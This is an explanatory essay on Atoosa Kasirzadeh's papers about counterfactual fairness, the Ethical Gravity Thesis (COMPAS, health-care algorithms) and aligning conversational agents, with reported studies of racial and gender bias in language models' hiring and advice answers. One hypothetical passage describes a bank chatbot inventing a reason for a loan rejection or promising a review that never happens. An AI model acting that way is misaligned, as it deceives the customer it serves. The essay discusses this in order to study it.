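# Atoosa Kasirzadeh on counterfactuals, fairness and aligning language models with human values, 2021–2023

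## Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the Humanising Machine Intelligence project and the three papers

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and applied mathematician who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. Between 2021 and 2023 she published three papers, each with one co-author, on what it takes for a computer system to treat people rightly. The first is about claims regarding what would have happened to a person of another race or gender. The second is about the limits of technical fixes for unjust systems, and the third is about standards of good speech for language models, the programs behind chatbots. All three are conceptual, with arguments and examples but no experiments. Kasirzadeh published the first two while she was a research fellow of the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. She wrote much of the third at DeepMind,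 Google's AI laboratory in London, and published it after moving to Edinburgh.

### From airline schedules to philosophy

Kasirzadeh worked on optimisation before she turned to ethics. She studied engineering and mathematics in Switzerland, Sweden and Iran, and in 2015 took a doctorate in applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique de Montréal. Her work there was on models and algorithms for large-scale decisions, according to ANU's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, a staff page from her time in Canberra. The practical problem was scheduling airline crews. She told Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* that she had used Air Canada's data to design personalised schedules for pilots and co-pilots, and that this and other industry work showed her how far computational systems influence organisations. She grew more interested in the values that people embed in such tools. Her change of interest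 is understandable, because somebody has to choose the measure by which a schedule counts as optimal.

Kasirzadeh completed a second doctorate, in the philosophy of science and technology, at the University of Toronto in 2021. She was still finishing it when she took up the ANU fellowship. She taught at ANU in 2020 and 2021, according to her homepage. She and another research fellow, Alban Grastien, taught one course in the computer science school, which ANU announced at the time as covering AI techniques for deciding under uncertainty and the moral and social implications of those decisions.

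In March 2021 she accepted a post at the University of Edinburgh, but first spent the summer and autumn at DeepMind as a visiting research scientist. She was at Edinburgh from January 2022 to June 2024, according to the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures, where she led research. She is now an assistant professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon, with a second affiliation in the department of Software and Societal Systems. Schmidt Sciences, which funds her current work on aligning AI with human values, also lists a part-time post at Google DeepMind.

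### The Humanising Machine Intelligence project

On 19 September 2018, four teams pitched for a single grant under ANU's Grand Challenges scheme, according to a blogger who was in the room (Higher Education Whisperer, *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, 2018). The Humanising Machine Intelligence project, led by Seth Lazar, the head of ANU's School of Philosophy, won. ANU announced at the launch that the grant was worth more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years. The project's members sometimes date its founding to the 2018 award and sometimes to 2019, when the work started.

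At the launch, the university promised AI that would represent "Australian values". Australians disagree about values, and Lazar addressed this in the same announcement without assuming that they share a single set. A democracy settles moral disagreement through voting, deliberation, public discussion and scrutiny by the press, and he wanted the values in machines to have the same sort of legitimacy. In a later call for doctoral students, ANU (2020) dropped the reference to Australian values and set the goal of "democratically, constitutionally, and culturally legitimate data and AI systems".

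By then the team had ten chief investigators from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, along with nine research fellows and three doctoral students. They planned first to find out what existing systems do to people, then to answer the underlying questions of principle, and only then to design something better. Some of those questions were very basic. For example, computer scientists have a mathematical theory of how an agent should choose over a sequence of steps, but the team pointed out that moral philosophers had no comparable theory for moral choices. The project's four themes were the use of AI to exercise power, the personalisation of online services, the ethics of autonomous machines, and the ways people and AI systems affect each other. Kasirzadeh's two papers of 2021 are closest to the theme of power, under which the team hoped to design systems that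 do not wrongfully discriminate.

The project continued past its first grant period. In 2023 it had more than forty members and a new director, the computer scientist Lexing Xie, according to *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), UT Austin's notice of a talk Xie gave there. One group was then studying over 100,000 everyday moral dilemmas posted to Reddit. Both leaders have since taken on other work at ANU. Xie directs its Integrated AI Network, and Lazar founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, whose website now houses the project's early pages.

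### Basic concepts, with one loan applicant

A hypothetical case from *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) introduces most of the vocabulary. Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000 a year, applies for a mortgage, and an algorithmic system turns her down.

The bank's software is an automated decision system. Kasirzadeh and Klein (2021), in *The Ethical Gravity Thesis*, use this term for any use of computers to make decisions in ethically relevant contexts, including simple scoring rules as well as the latest machine learning. The system contains a predictor, which turns data about Nora into a score or forecast. It might use her income, debts and past repayments to estimate a 70 per cent chance that she will repay. The bank also needs a rule for turning the forecast into a decision, such as lending only to people with a chance above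 80 per cent, and it can change that rule without changing the predictor.

Nora's race and sex are protected attributes, which means that treating people unequally because of them is legally or morally suspect. Deleting them from the bank's data would do little to prevent unequal treatment, because other facts about her, such as her address, may be a good guide to her race.

Kasirzadeh and Smart explain that researchers have mostly used one of two kinds of test to check whether a predictor like the bank's is fair. A test of group fairness checks whether some statistic of the predictor's behaviour is approximately equal across demographic groups. A test of individual fairness compares the predictor's behaviour across similar individuals.

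A bank can pass the group test while failing the individual one, or the reverse. Suppose 100 Latino and 100 white applicants come to the bank, and it approves 50 from each group. It passes the group test because the approval rates are equal. But it fails the individual test if it rejects Nora and gives a mortgage to a white applicant with the same income, debts and repayment record. Now suppose that it approves only those who earn at least $60,000, and that 60 of the white applicants but only 30 of the Latino applicants earn that much. People with the same income always get the same answer, so if income is what makes applicants similar, the bank passes the individual test. But it fails the group test because it approves Latino applicants at half the rate of white applicants.

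The condition "if income is what makes applicants similar" matters because someone has to decide which similarities count, and they can't settle that with statistics. Counterfactual fairness, which Kasirzadeh and Smart call the most popular proposal for making sense of individual fairness, compares Nora with an imagined Nora of another race or gender rather than with another applicant.

Suppose, finally, that Nora opens the bank's chat window and asks why it rejected her. A conversational agent replies, which is a language model that answers people in natural language. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) describes such models as statistical: they calculate how probable a given sequence of text is, after training on material that ranges from Wikipedia articles to computer code. A probable answer can still be a bad one if, for example, the agent invents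 a reason for the rejection or promises a review that the bank will never carry out. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with appropriate human norms or values. It is hard to say which norms are appropriate, because Nora may want a frank answer and the bank a guarded one. An engineer aligning the agent has to know whose standard to use and what a good answer to Nora's question would be.

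### Metrics and guidelines around 2020

By 2020 it was well known that automated decision systems could do harm. Kasirzadeh and Klein cite studies finding that advertisements for highly paid jobs were more likely to reach men, and that facial recognition worked less well on women and Black people. What to do about such harm was much less clear, and the available advice came in two very different forms.

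Governments and other bodies had published several dozen ethical guidelines in non-technical language. Kasirzadeh and Klein found these often vague and lacking detailed means of enforcement. A guideline to be fair doesn't help Nora's bank choose between the group test and the individual one. Computer scientists had produced a large technical literature of fairness metrics that are precise enough to program. But a bank can satisfy a metric and still sell a loan designed to ruin the borrower, and Kasirzadeh and Klein warn of "ethics washing", in which a company makes minor technical changes to protect its image and carries on as before. They wanted a framework that would relate the guidelines and the metrics to each other.

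Kasirzadeh and Gabriel saw a similar gap in work on language models. Developers were trying to remove particular harms, such as stereotypes and hateful speech. That is useful, but it can leave open what good speech is, because an agent that never insults a user may still tell them nothing of value.

Philosophers had long argued about these questions, including what race is, what makes a statement about an unreal situation true, and how context contributes to meaning. Kasirzadeh and Smart complain of "a surprising lack of engagement" with this literature among people using counterfactuals in machine learning. Money and jobs probably mattered too. ANU's grant brought philosophers and computer scientists together in weekly meetings, and technology companies were employing people to work on such questions. Two of Kasirzadeh's three co-authors, Andrew Smart at Google and Iason Gabriel at DeepMind,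 worked for companies that build the systems under discussion.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had written about bias in computer systems in 1996, well before this movement, and its reach within philosophy was limited. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on conceptual issues in algorithmic bias, still describes the topic as relatively untouched within analytic philosophy. This may be partly because of where the work appeared. Kasirzadeh's two papers of 2021 came out in the proceedings of computing conferences, where their intended readers were more likely than other philosophers to find them.

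### The three papers and their ties to ANU

Kasirzadeh and Smart published their paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held online from 3 to 10 March 2021. They ask whether, given what race is, a claim such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan" can be true or false. They conclude that it often cannot, and they offer a set of tenets for researchers who still want to use such claims. Kasirzadeh had been presenting the argument at workshops since September 2020. She listed two affiliations on the paper, Toronto and ANU.

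*The Ethical Gravity Thesis* has the closest connection with Humanising Machine Intelligence. Its co-author, Colin Klein, is an ANU philosopher who took part in the project's public launch, and he and Kasirzadeh credit the project with supporting their work. Kasirzadeh again listed both Toronto and ANU as her affiliations. The paper is from the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held online from 19 to 21 May 2021. It asks whether a conscientious programmer can make a bad system ethical, and its opening example is software that identifies borrowers who will never quite manage to repay a payday loan. Kasirzadeh and Klein answer that the programmer can avoid adding new wrongs but should not expect to remove those that come with the system's purpose.

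In 2021, Kasirzadeh also published a paper on fairness and data protection assessments with Damian Clifford, another fellow of the project, and an article of her own on the role of mathematics in the empirical sciences.

The language-model paper has a different origin. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel released it in September 2022, and it appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in April 2023, according to the bibliography of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They ask which norms a conversational agent should follow, and argue that the answer varies with the purpose of the conversation, so that a scientific exchange, a political debate and storytelling call for different standards. Kasirzadeh's affiliation on the paper is Edinburgh. The acknowledgements date "significant portions" of it to her time at DeepMind and don't mention ANU or the project. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do draw on the Canberra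 work in a footnote, where they cite *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* for its account of the levels at which one can describe a machine learning system.

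## Counterfactuals about race and gender in machine learning

Kasirzadeh and Smart criticized two techniques from 2017: counterfactual fairness, and counterfactual explanation, which tells people why a system decided against them. Both depend on statements about what would have happened if some fact, such as a person's race or gender, had been different.

### The two techniques

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote counterfactual fairness as an equation, which requires the prediction for a person to stay the same when her group changes. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other facts on record about the person, and U the background factors that nobody observes, such as ability. In slightly simplified notation, Ŷ(a) is the prediction that results from setting A to the value a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every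 other group a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The facts after the vertical bar describe the actual person and are the same on both sides, so the equation compares her with herself under two settings of A. Kasirzadeh and Smart print the last term as A = a′, which makes the right-hand side describe a different person who really belongs to the other group and has the same record. Any predictor that ignores race and uses only the record would satisfy that version. The slip doesn't affect their main arguments, which are about whether it makes sense to set A at all.

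The 2017 paper uses the example of predicting law students' average grades in their first year. The data came from a survey of 21,790 American law students, which also recorded their race, sex, earlier grades and score on the LSAT entrance exam. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influence all the grades and scores, so they could not use the earlier grades or LSAT scores directly. Instead, they assumed that each student has an unobserved level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, which also influences the grades and scores. They estimated this level for each student and predicted from that estimate alone. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used race, sex, earlier grades and LSAT scores. They also simulated students from their causal model and switched each one's race or sex. The predictions of the predictor that used all four changed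 when they switched race, but hardly at all when they switched sex.

Counterfactual explanations come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). They are meant to give people information they can use without understanding the software, such as "if your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan". A program finds these explanations by searching for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired result.

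The search can change race as well as income. When Wachter and colleagues tried it on the law-school data, the explanation for one Black student was that the predicted grade would have been average if the LSAT score was 33.5 "and you were 'white'". They regarded this as useful evidence that the prediction depended on race. They are right about the software, since anyone with access can change the entry for race and run the program again, but it is much less clear what the explanation means as a claim about the student.

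### Possible worlds and causal models

Philosophers have two main methods for deciding whether a counterfactual is true. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the first, which uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. On this method, "If Suzy had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered" is true if the window stays whole in the worlds most like ours where Suzy doesn't throw. Kasirzadeh and Smart connect this method with counterfactual explanations, because the smallest change to the input corresponds to the most similar world.

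The second method uses a causal model, a set of variables and equations that specify which variables influence which. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop it, and counterfactual fairness relies on it. One first works out a person's background factors from the known facts about her, then replaces the equation for A with the new value, and finally recalculates everything that A influences.

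Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that

LSAT = 150 + 10U + 5S − A,

where U is ability, S is 1 for good schooling and 0 for bad, and A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Only the advantaged get good schooling, so S = 1 − A. An applicant from the disadvantaged group scores 159. Since her A is 1 and her S is 0, her ability U must be 1. Now set A to 0. If her schooling changes too, she scores 150 + 10 + 5 = 165. If it stays as it was, she scores 160. A law school with a cut-off of 162 would admit her in the first case and reject her in the second, so the two readings disagree about whether she would have got in.

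Kusner and colleagues' definition gives 165, because it holds fixed only what A does not influence. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the method as supposing that everything else about the person stays the same, which seems to imply 160, although they mention the correct rule later. The original proposal also has a variant that can give 160, for cases in which the analyst judges some of A's influence acceptable, such as women applying more often than men to courses that reject most applicants. The equations don't determine whether unequal schooling is acceptable in that sense, so someone has to decide.

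### Can anyone vary a person's race?

Kasirzadeh and Smart's first argument is about ontology, the study of what kinds of things there are. To suppose that Nora is not Latina, we need some idea of what race is, and they consider three views. Racial sceptics believe that races don't exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Social constructivists believe that race is real but was created by history and power. Kasirzadeh and Smart use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's version, which says we should keep the concept of race because we need it to fight injustice. They infer that race arguably can't be varied apart from that fight. The third view is that race is a biological trait, like skin tone. We could easily switch such a trait without changing the rest of the person, but the biology behind this view is discredited. They conclude that it is perhaps the only view that fits counterfactual fairness.

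There are other views besides these three. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thin from thick constructivism. Thin constructivists hold that a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, though society gives those traits their importance. It seems possible to vary those traits without believing in biological races. Some biological views also differ from the discredited one. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer, for example, has identified races with genetic clusters of people, which may overlap.

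Constructivism by itself also doesn't show that race and gender cannot be varied in a counterfactual. Money is a social creation, and nobody objects to asking what would have happened if Nora had earned $60,000. Checking for racial discrimination in lending is surely part of fighting injustice, so it seems consistent with Haslanger's purpose for the concept of race.

Thick constructivism makes for a better argument. On this view, social facts such as schooling, housing and names are part of a person's race rather than effects of it. This creates a difficulty for causal models, which Mossé and colleagues credit to Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose work Kasirzadeh and Smart build on. A causal model requires that one can change each variable separately, but nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. If bad schooling is part of belonging to the disadvantaged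 group, then the model wrongly treats schooling as an effect of A, and the figure of 160 is for an applicant who has left the group but kept part of her membership.

### Perceived race and other replies

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated such doubts. They thought it "counterproductive" to deny that race can be a cause, and pointed to experiments that randomise the names on job applications. These experiments vary one aspect of race, which is how an employer perceives it. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no universally agreed perception of race, and that we need a theory of what race is before we can discuss how we perceive it.

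I don't think this reply works as it stands, because a recruiter can take an applicant called Jamal to be Black without having any theory of race. The experiment requires only that the name affects what the recruiter believes. Mossé and colleagues give a better reply, that the original problem also arises for perceptions of race. A recruiter who reads a Black-sounding name may also see the applicant's university and work experience differently, so perceptions of race are hard to separate from perceptions of the rest of the application.

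Using perceived race also narrows the question. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, recommend it partly in response to Kasirzadeh and Smart, and they insist that researchers specify when the perception occurs and what produces it. If the perceiver is an admissions officer, the applicant's score of 159 is already fixed when the officer opens her file. An officer who applies the same cut-off to everyone passes the test, whatever happened at the applicant's school. Rahmattalabi and Xiang accept that a late starting point hides earlier discrimination. Such a starting point is reasonable for a court that wants to know what one employer did. But the law-school model was meant to correct for the effect of race on the scores themselves, and experiments with names on applications do little to support that correction.

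Mossé and colleagues defend the view that race itself is a cause, even for thick constructivists, by comparing race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson disc because it is red, and also because it is crimson. These explanations don't compete, since "red" is a more general description of the same colour. Race, they propose, is likewise a general description of many particular facts about a person, and changing someone's race means changing enough of those facts. They put race and the particular facts in two separate models, so no intervention has to change race while holding those facts fixed.

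This removes the incoherence, but it works only if the different ways of changing someone's race have roughly the same effect. Any change from red to blue will stop the bird pecking, but in the toy example, changing the group raises the score by six points or by one, depending on whether schooling also changes. Mossé and colleagues say that whether race meets this condition is largely an empirical question, but that someone must still make a moral judgement about which comparisons matter for discrimination.

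Other researchers avoid changing race at all. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus (one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness) and Stoyanovich (2024) cite Kasirzadeh and Smart among the critics whose doubts they address. They keep a person's group fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Suppose an employer hires anyone who either belongs to the majority or has the right qualifications. Minority applicants then need the qualifications to get the job, while majority applicants do not. The method detects this inequality without imagining that anyone's race is different. It still requires a measure of how similar the alternative circumstances are to the real ones, and similarity is the subject of Kasirzadeh and Smart's second argument.

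### Similarity and standpoint

Second, Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that there is no neutral way to choose which worlds count as most similar to ours, and that a counterfactual can be true on one choice and false on another. They use a well-known example from philosophy: "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." This seems true, but a world with a nuclear holocaust is very different from ours, so a simple measure of similarity would rank worlds in which the button fails as closer to ours.

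Lewis answered this example with his guidelines, which give great weight to an exact match of particular facts. A world in which Nixon presses the button can match ours exactly until just before he does so. The guidelines are much less help with Nora. If her race depends on her ancestry, a world in which she is not Latina has to differ from ours before she was born, and it's hard to say which facts about her later life should stay the same.

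The argument applies to counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures of distance on the same law-school predictor. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28. With one measure, the nearest change that gave an average prediction was to be white with a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale, and an LSAT score of 28.9. With another, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the LSAT score rose to 33.5. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended giving people several explanations. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, go further and propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. Nora could then see what happens when she changes her income, her address or the entry for her race.

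Kasirzadeh and Smart say that causal models also build on Lewis's ordering of worlds. This is doubtful, at least for the calculation that counterfactual fairness uses. The figure of 165 came from the equations, and no step involved ranking worlds by similarity.

They are more convincing when they say that every causal model reflects a standpoint. Someone chose to include schooling and to make it depend on A. Kusner and colleagues concede that data could never fully settle such choices, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and even the same experiments. They advise treating the equations as provisional conjectures. That is honest, but it means that two competent analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same predictor, and no experiment could show which of them was right.

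### The ten-row checklist

Kasirzadeh and Smart offer ten sets of questions for designers to answer before using counterfactuals, but don't ask for a ban. The questions are shown here for the claim "had Nora not been Latina, she would have got the loan".

| Assumption | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Ontological perspective | What is race? |
| Ontological choice | Which view of race does the bank adopt, and why? |
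| Ontological knowledge | Whom did it consult about race? |
| Semantic choice | Does it use similar worlds or a causal model, and why? |
| Evaluation reliability | Would the other method give a different answer? |
| Similarity choice | What does it lose by considering only worlds where Nora is the same except for her race? |
| Comparison criteria | What justifies keeping her income and address fixed? |
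| Idealization | What goes missing when her race becomes the value of a variable? |
| Context | How does race work in society, and does that conflict with varying it alone? |
| Ethical and social harm | Could the bank's view of race get in the way of fighting racial injustice? |

Suppose the bank answers that "race" means the race a loan officer infers from Nora's surname. It then has a good reason to keep her income and address fixed, since both were in the file before the officer read it. The question about context is harder for the bank to answer, because her income and address may reflect earlier discrimination, which this test would miss.

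The checklist helps bring such things out, but it sets no standard for the answers, so a bank could fill in all ten rows badly and carry on. The checklist is also closer to the other side's position than the paper's tone suggests. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 defence of the approach, recommended causal models because they make assumptions about fairness explicit.

Some computer scientists changed their work in response to the criticism. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) cites it in explaining why its analysis leaves race out. Others continued to use counterfactuals that vary race, which language models soon made very easy.

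### Swapping names in prompts to language models

In a name-swap test, researchers give a model two versions of a request that differ only in a name associated with a race or gender. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real American jobs. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. For each profile, the model had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

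GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave a yes answer 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. A field experiment with 108 large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer clear after a correction for testing many models. The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

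Other tests have given different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several, including one in which Black women received the worst advice across 42 prompt templates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that results also depended on the wording of a job advertisement, with models favouring non-White candidates when it used inclusive language and penalising them when it used coded language about cultural fit.

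Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether it matters how researchers signal a user's race. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. For each signal, they measured how the answers shifted from those the model gave without it. The shifts for Black and White users were almost the same when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of about 0.98), but the shifts for users of the same race were less similar across different types of signal (0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race did better.

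Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism applies only partly to these tests. A researcher who replaces "Greg" with "Jamal" knows exactly what has changed, and needs no theory of race to see whether the output changes. It is harder to justify calling the result the effect of race. Mossé and colleagues had said that this makes sense only if different ways of changing race have similar effects, and for these models they often don't.

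Perceived race cannot always be used as a substitute either. When Tonneau and colleagues prompted OLMo-2, one of the three models, to guess users' race, it never classified users as Black from their African American English. Yet the dialect produced larger disparities in OLMo-2's advice than in the advice of either of the other two models.

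## The Ethical Gravity Thesis and the limits of technical fixes

In Kasirzadeh and Klein's payday-loan example, a programmer at a predatory lender has to find borrowers who will stay trapped in debt and keep paying interest, without being driven to bankruptcy or suicide. To make the system more ethical, she could optimise a fairness metric, remove race and sex from the data, and publish a "model card" that documents how she built the predictor. The software would still trap people in debt, but at the same rate for every race.

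### Four ways to describe a loan system

Kasirzadeh and Klein adapt a framework from David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped cognitive science, to work out which problems the programmer can fix. Marr asked, for example, how we see the edges of objects. A scientist can describe this ability in four ways: by its goal, which is to find edges; by a mathematical problem, which is to find where brightness changes most sharply across the image; by a procedure for solving that problem; or by the neurons that carry out the procedure. Many readers of Marr count only the last three as levels of analysis, but Kasirzadeh and Klein also count the goal.

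At the functional level, the loan system is a way to profit from people who keep paying and never clear the debt. This is how a manager or salesperson might describe it. Kasirzadeh and Klein also include in this level the regulations, expectations and social practices that make such lending possible.

The computational level is the mathematical problem. Suppose the programmer estimates how likely each applicant is to clear the loan, go bankrupt, or keep paying indefinitely. The problem is to find everyone whose chance of paying indefinitely is above 70 per cent. An applicant with a 15 per cent chance of clearing the loan and a 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy has a 75 per cent chance of paying indefinitely, so he gets the loan.

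The algorithmic level covers the procedure for making these estimates, such as a regression or a decision tree, and how it represents each applicant. The implementational level covers the running code, the records of past borrowers that the programmer trains it on, and the logs and audits.

Putting datasets at the lowest level is controversial, because Marr's lowest level is traditionally read as covering only hardware. Kasirzadeh and Klein reply that hardware alone is rarely of ethical interest, and that an algorithm in the abstract is different from a particular program running on particular data. They compare a dataset to the light that enters the eye. The comparison works less well for machine learning, where the dataset is below the learning algorithm in the hierarchy but also helps determine which function the finished predictor computes. If a lender's programmer trains the same algorithm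 on borrowers from another city, the resulting predictor assigns the same applicant different probabilities.

### The thesis and the argument for it

The Ethical Gravity Thesis is that if an ethical problem arises at one level, we should expect it to persist at all lower levels. Lower levels can also add problems of their own. Because the thesis is about what to expect, it allows for exceptions as long as they are neither frequent nor robust. Kasirzadeh and Klein use "ethical problem" to mean harmful effects, such as exploitation or worse inequality, whether or not anyone intended them.

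They argue that the problem remains whether or not a lower level faithfully carries out the level above it.

The faithful case depends on realization, which they explain with the task of alphabetising a list of books. Many mathematical functions fit this task, since they can differ in how they handle duplicates or non-Latin characters, and many procedures can compute each function. Any of these is a way of alphabetising the books, but the task doesn't require any particular one. In the same way, every faithful version of the loan system is a specific way of profiting from people who can't escape their debt, so the harm remains.

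In the other case, the software carries out its specification in some contexts and fails in others. Suppose the programmer secretly lowers the scores of the most desperate applicants so that the lender rejects them. This would help the applicants, but Kasirzadeh and Klein doubt it would last. A colleague reviewing the code might notice the change, or a test on past borrowers might show that the software was missing profitable customers. The programmer could lose her job, and a contractor who did the same could lose the contract. These pressures come from the owners, who don't want the system to be kinder. Kasirzadeh and Klein add that nobody has to be malicious, because norms and institutional designs can keep a harmful practice going by inertia.

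### COMPAS and unequal base rates

Their main real-world example is COMPAS, commercial software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as high risk and checked who was arrested again within two years. These results are from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with base rates calculated from the same data.

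| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those labelled high risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica saw racial bias in the last two rows. The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) recounts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

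FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, suppose two groups of 600 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In the first group, 300 people reoffend, and the software labels 65 per cent of them, or 195, high risk. Those 195 are 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk, so another 130 are labelled wrongly, which is 43 per cent of the 300 who don't reoffend. In the second group, 240 people reoffend and 156 of them are labelled high risk, so another 104 are labelled wrongly, which is 29 per cent of the 360 who don't reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to receive it in the first.

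If base rates differ between groups and the label is equally reliable for each, the two error rates can't both be equal across groups unless the label is never wrong or the software identifies no true positives. Kasirzadeh and Klein trace the unequal base rates to injustice in society, which belongs to the functional level. They conclude that no algorithm or implementation could lessen the resulting problem.

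This goes further than the mathematics, which rules out equal false positive rates but not lower ones or a smaller gap. If PPV rose to 0.9 in the example, the rates would fall to about 7 and 5 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 14 points to about 2. Fewer people who would not reoffend would be labelled high risk. However, nobody has shown how to predict reoffending that well, and ProPublica found COMPAS right only 61 per cent of the time.

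Designers can also choose which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova points out that a court could use a different cut-off for each group and accept a label that is somewhat less reliable for one group. If a high-risk label added twelve months to a sentence, then at the rates in the table, Black defendants who never reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. Equal false positive rates would remove that difference. But a court could also equalise the rates by wrongly labelling more white defendants, which would help no one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises many fairness methods for "levelling down" in this way, and proposes setting minimum standards for every group instead.

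The base rates are open to question. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly affects the error rates. A bigger problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, some of the difference in base rates comes from the decision to treat arrest as the outcome, which is a decision at the computational level.

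Kasirzadeh and Klein also use COMPAS to support their claim about institutions. In August 2020, an FAQ on the vendor's website said the algorithm was not racially biased because it didn't consider race. They infer that the criminal justice agencies buying it found this answer adequate and would treat a fairer version as defective. This is plausible, but an FAQ is weak evidence of what the buyers thought. A stronger test would be to offer them the fairer version and see whether they took it.

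### Health care, faces and upward constraints

Problems can also arise below the functional level. In their 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The goal was to help people with complex health needs, but the software predicted what each patient would cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. So at the score required for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

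Kasirzadeh and Klein report that 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black, and that an unbiased algorithm would have raised this to about 47 per cent. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used health records from the year the software had to predict, which no working system would have. When they trained new predictors, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group with the one for cost and 26.7 per cent with the one for chronic illnesses. Changing the mathematical problem from predicting cost to predicting chronic illnesses therefore corrected much of the fault, though the share of Black patients remained below the simulated figure.

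Leaving the fault in place and relying on doctors to correct for it worked much worse. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance. This result is some of the best evidence for the thesis, although Kasirzadeh and Klein use the case mainly to show how a new problem can enter.

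Where the fault lies also depends on how the programme's goal is described. Kasirzadeh and Klein assume that the aim was to help those who would benefit most, which makes cost a poor translation of a good goal. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programme was partly meant to save money. If that was its real purpose, predicting cost was faithful to it, and the fault was at the functional level.

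Kasirzadeh and Klein draw a clearer contrast using facial recognition. Some software that guesses people's gender is least accurate for Black women. A better dataset may solve the same problem in a harmless tool, such as one that unlocks phones. But if police use facial recognition for unjust surveillance, a better dataset makes the surveillance more accurate without making it just.

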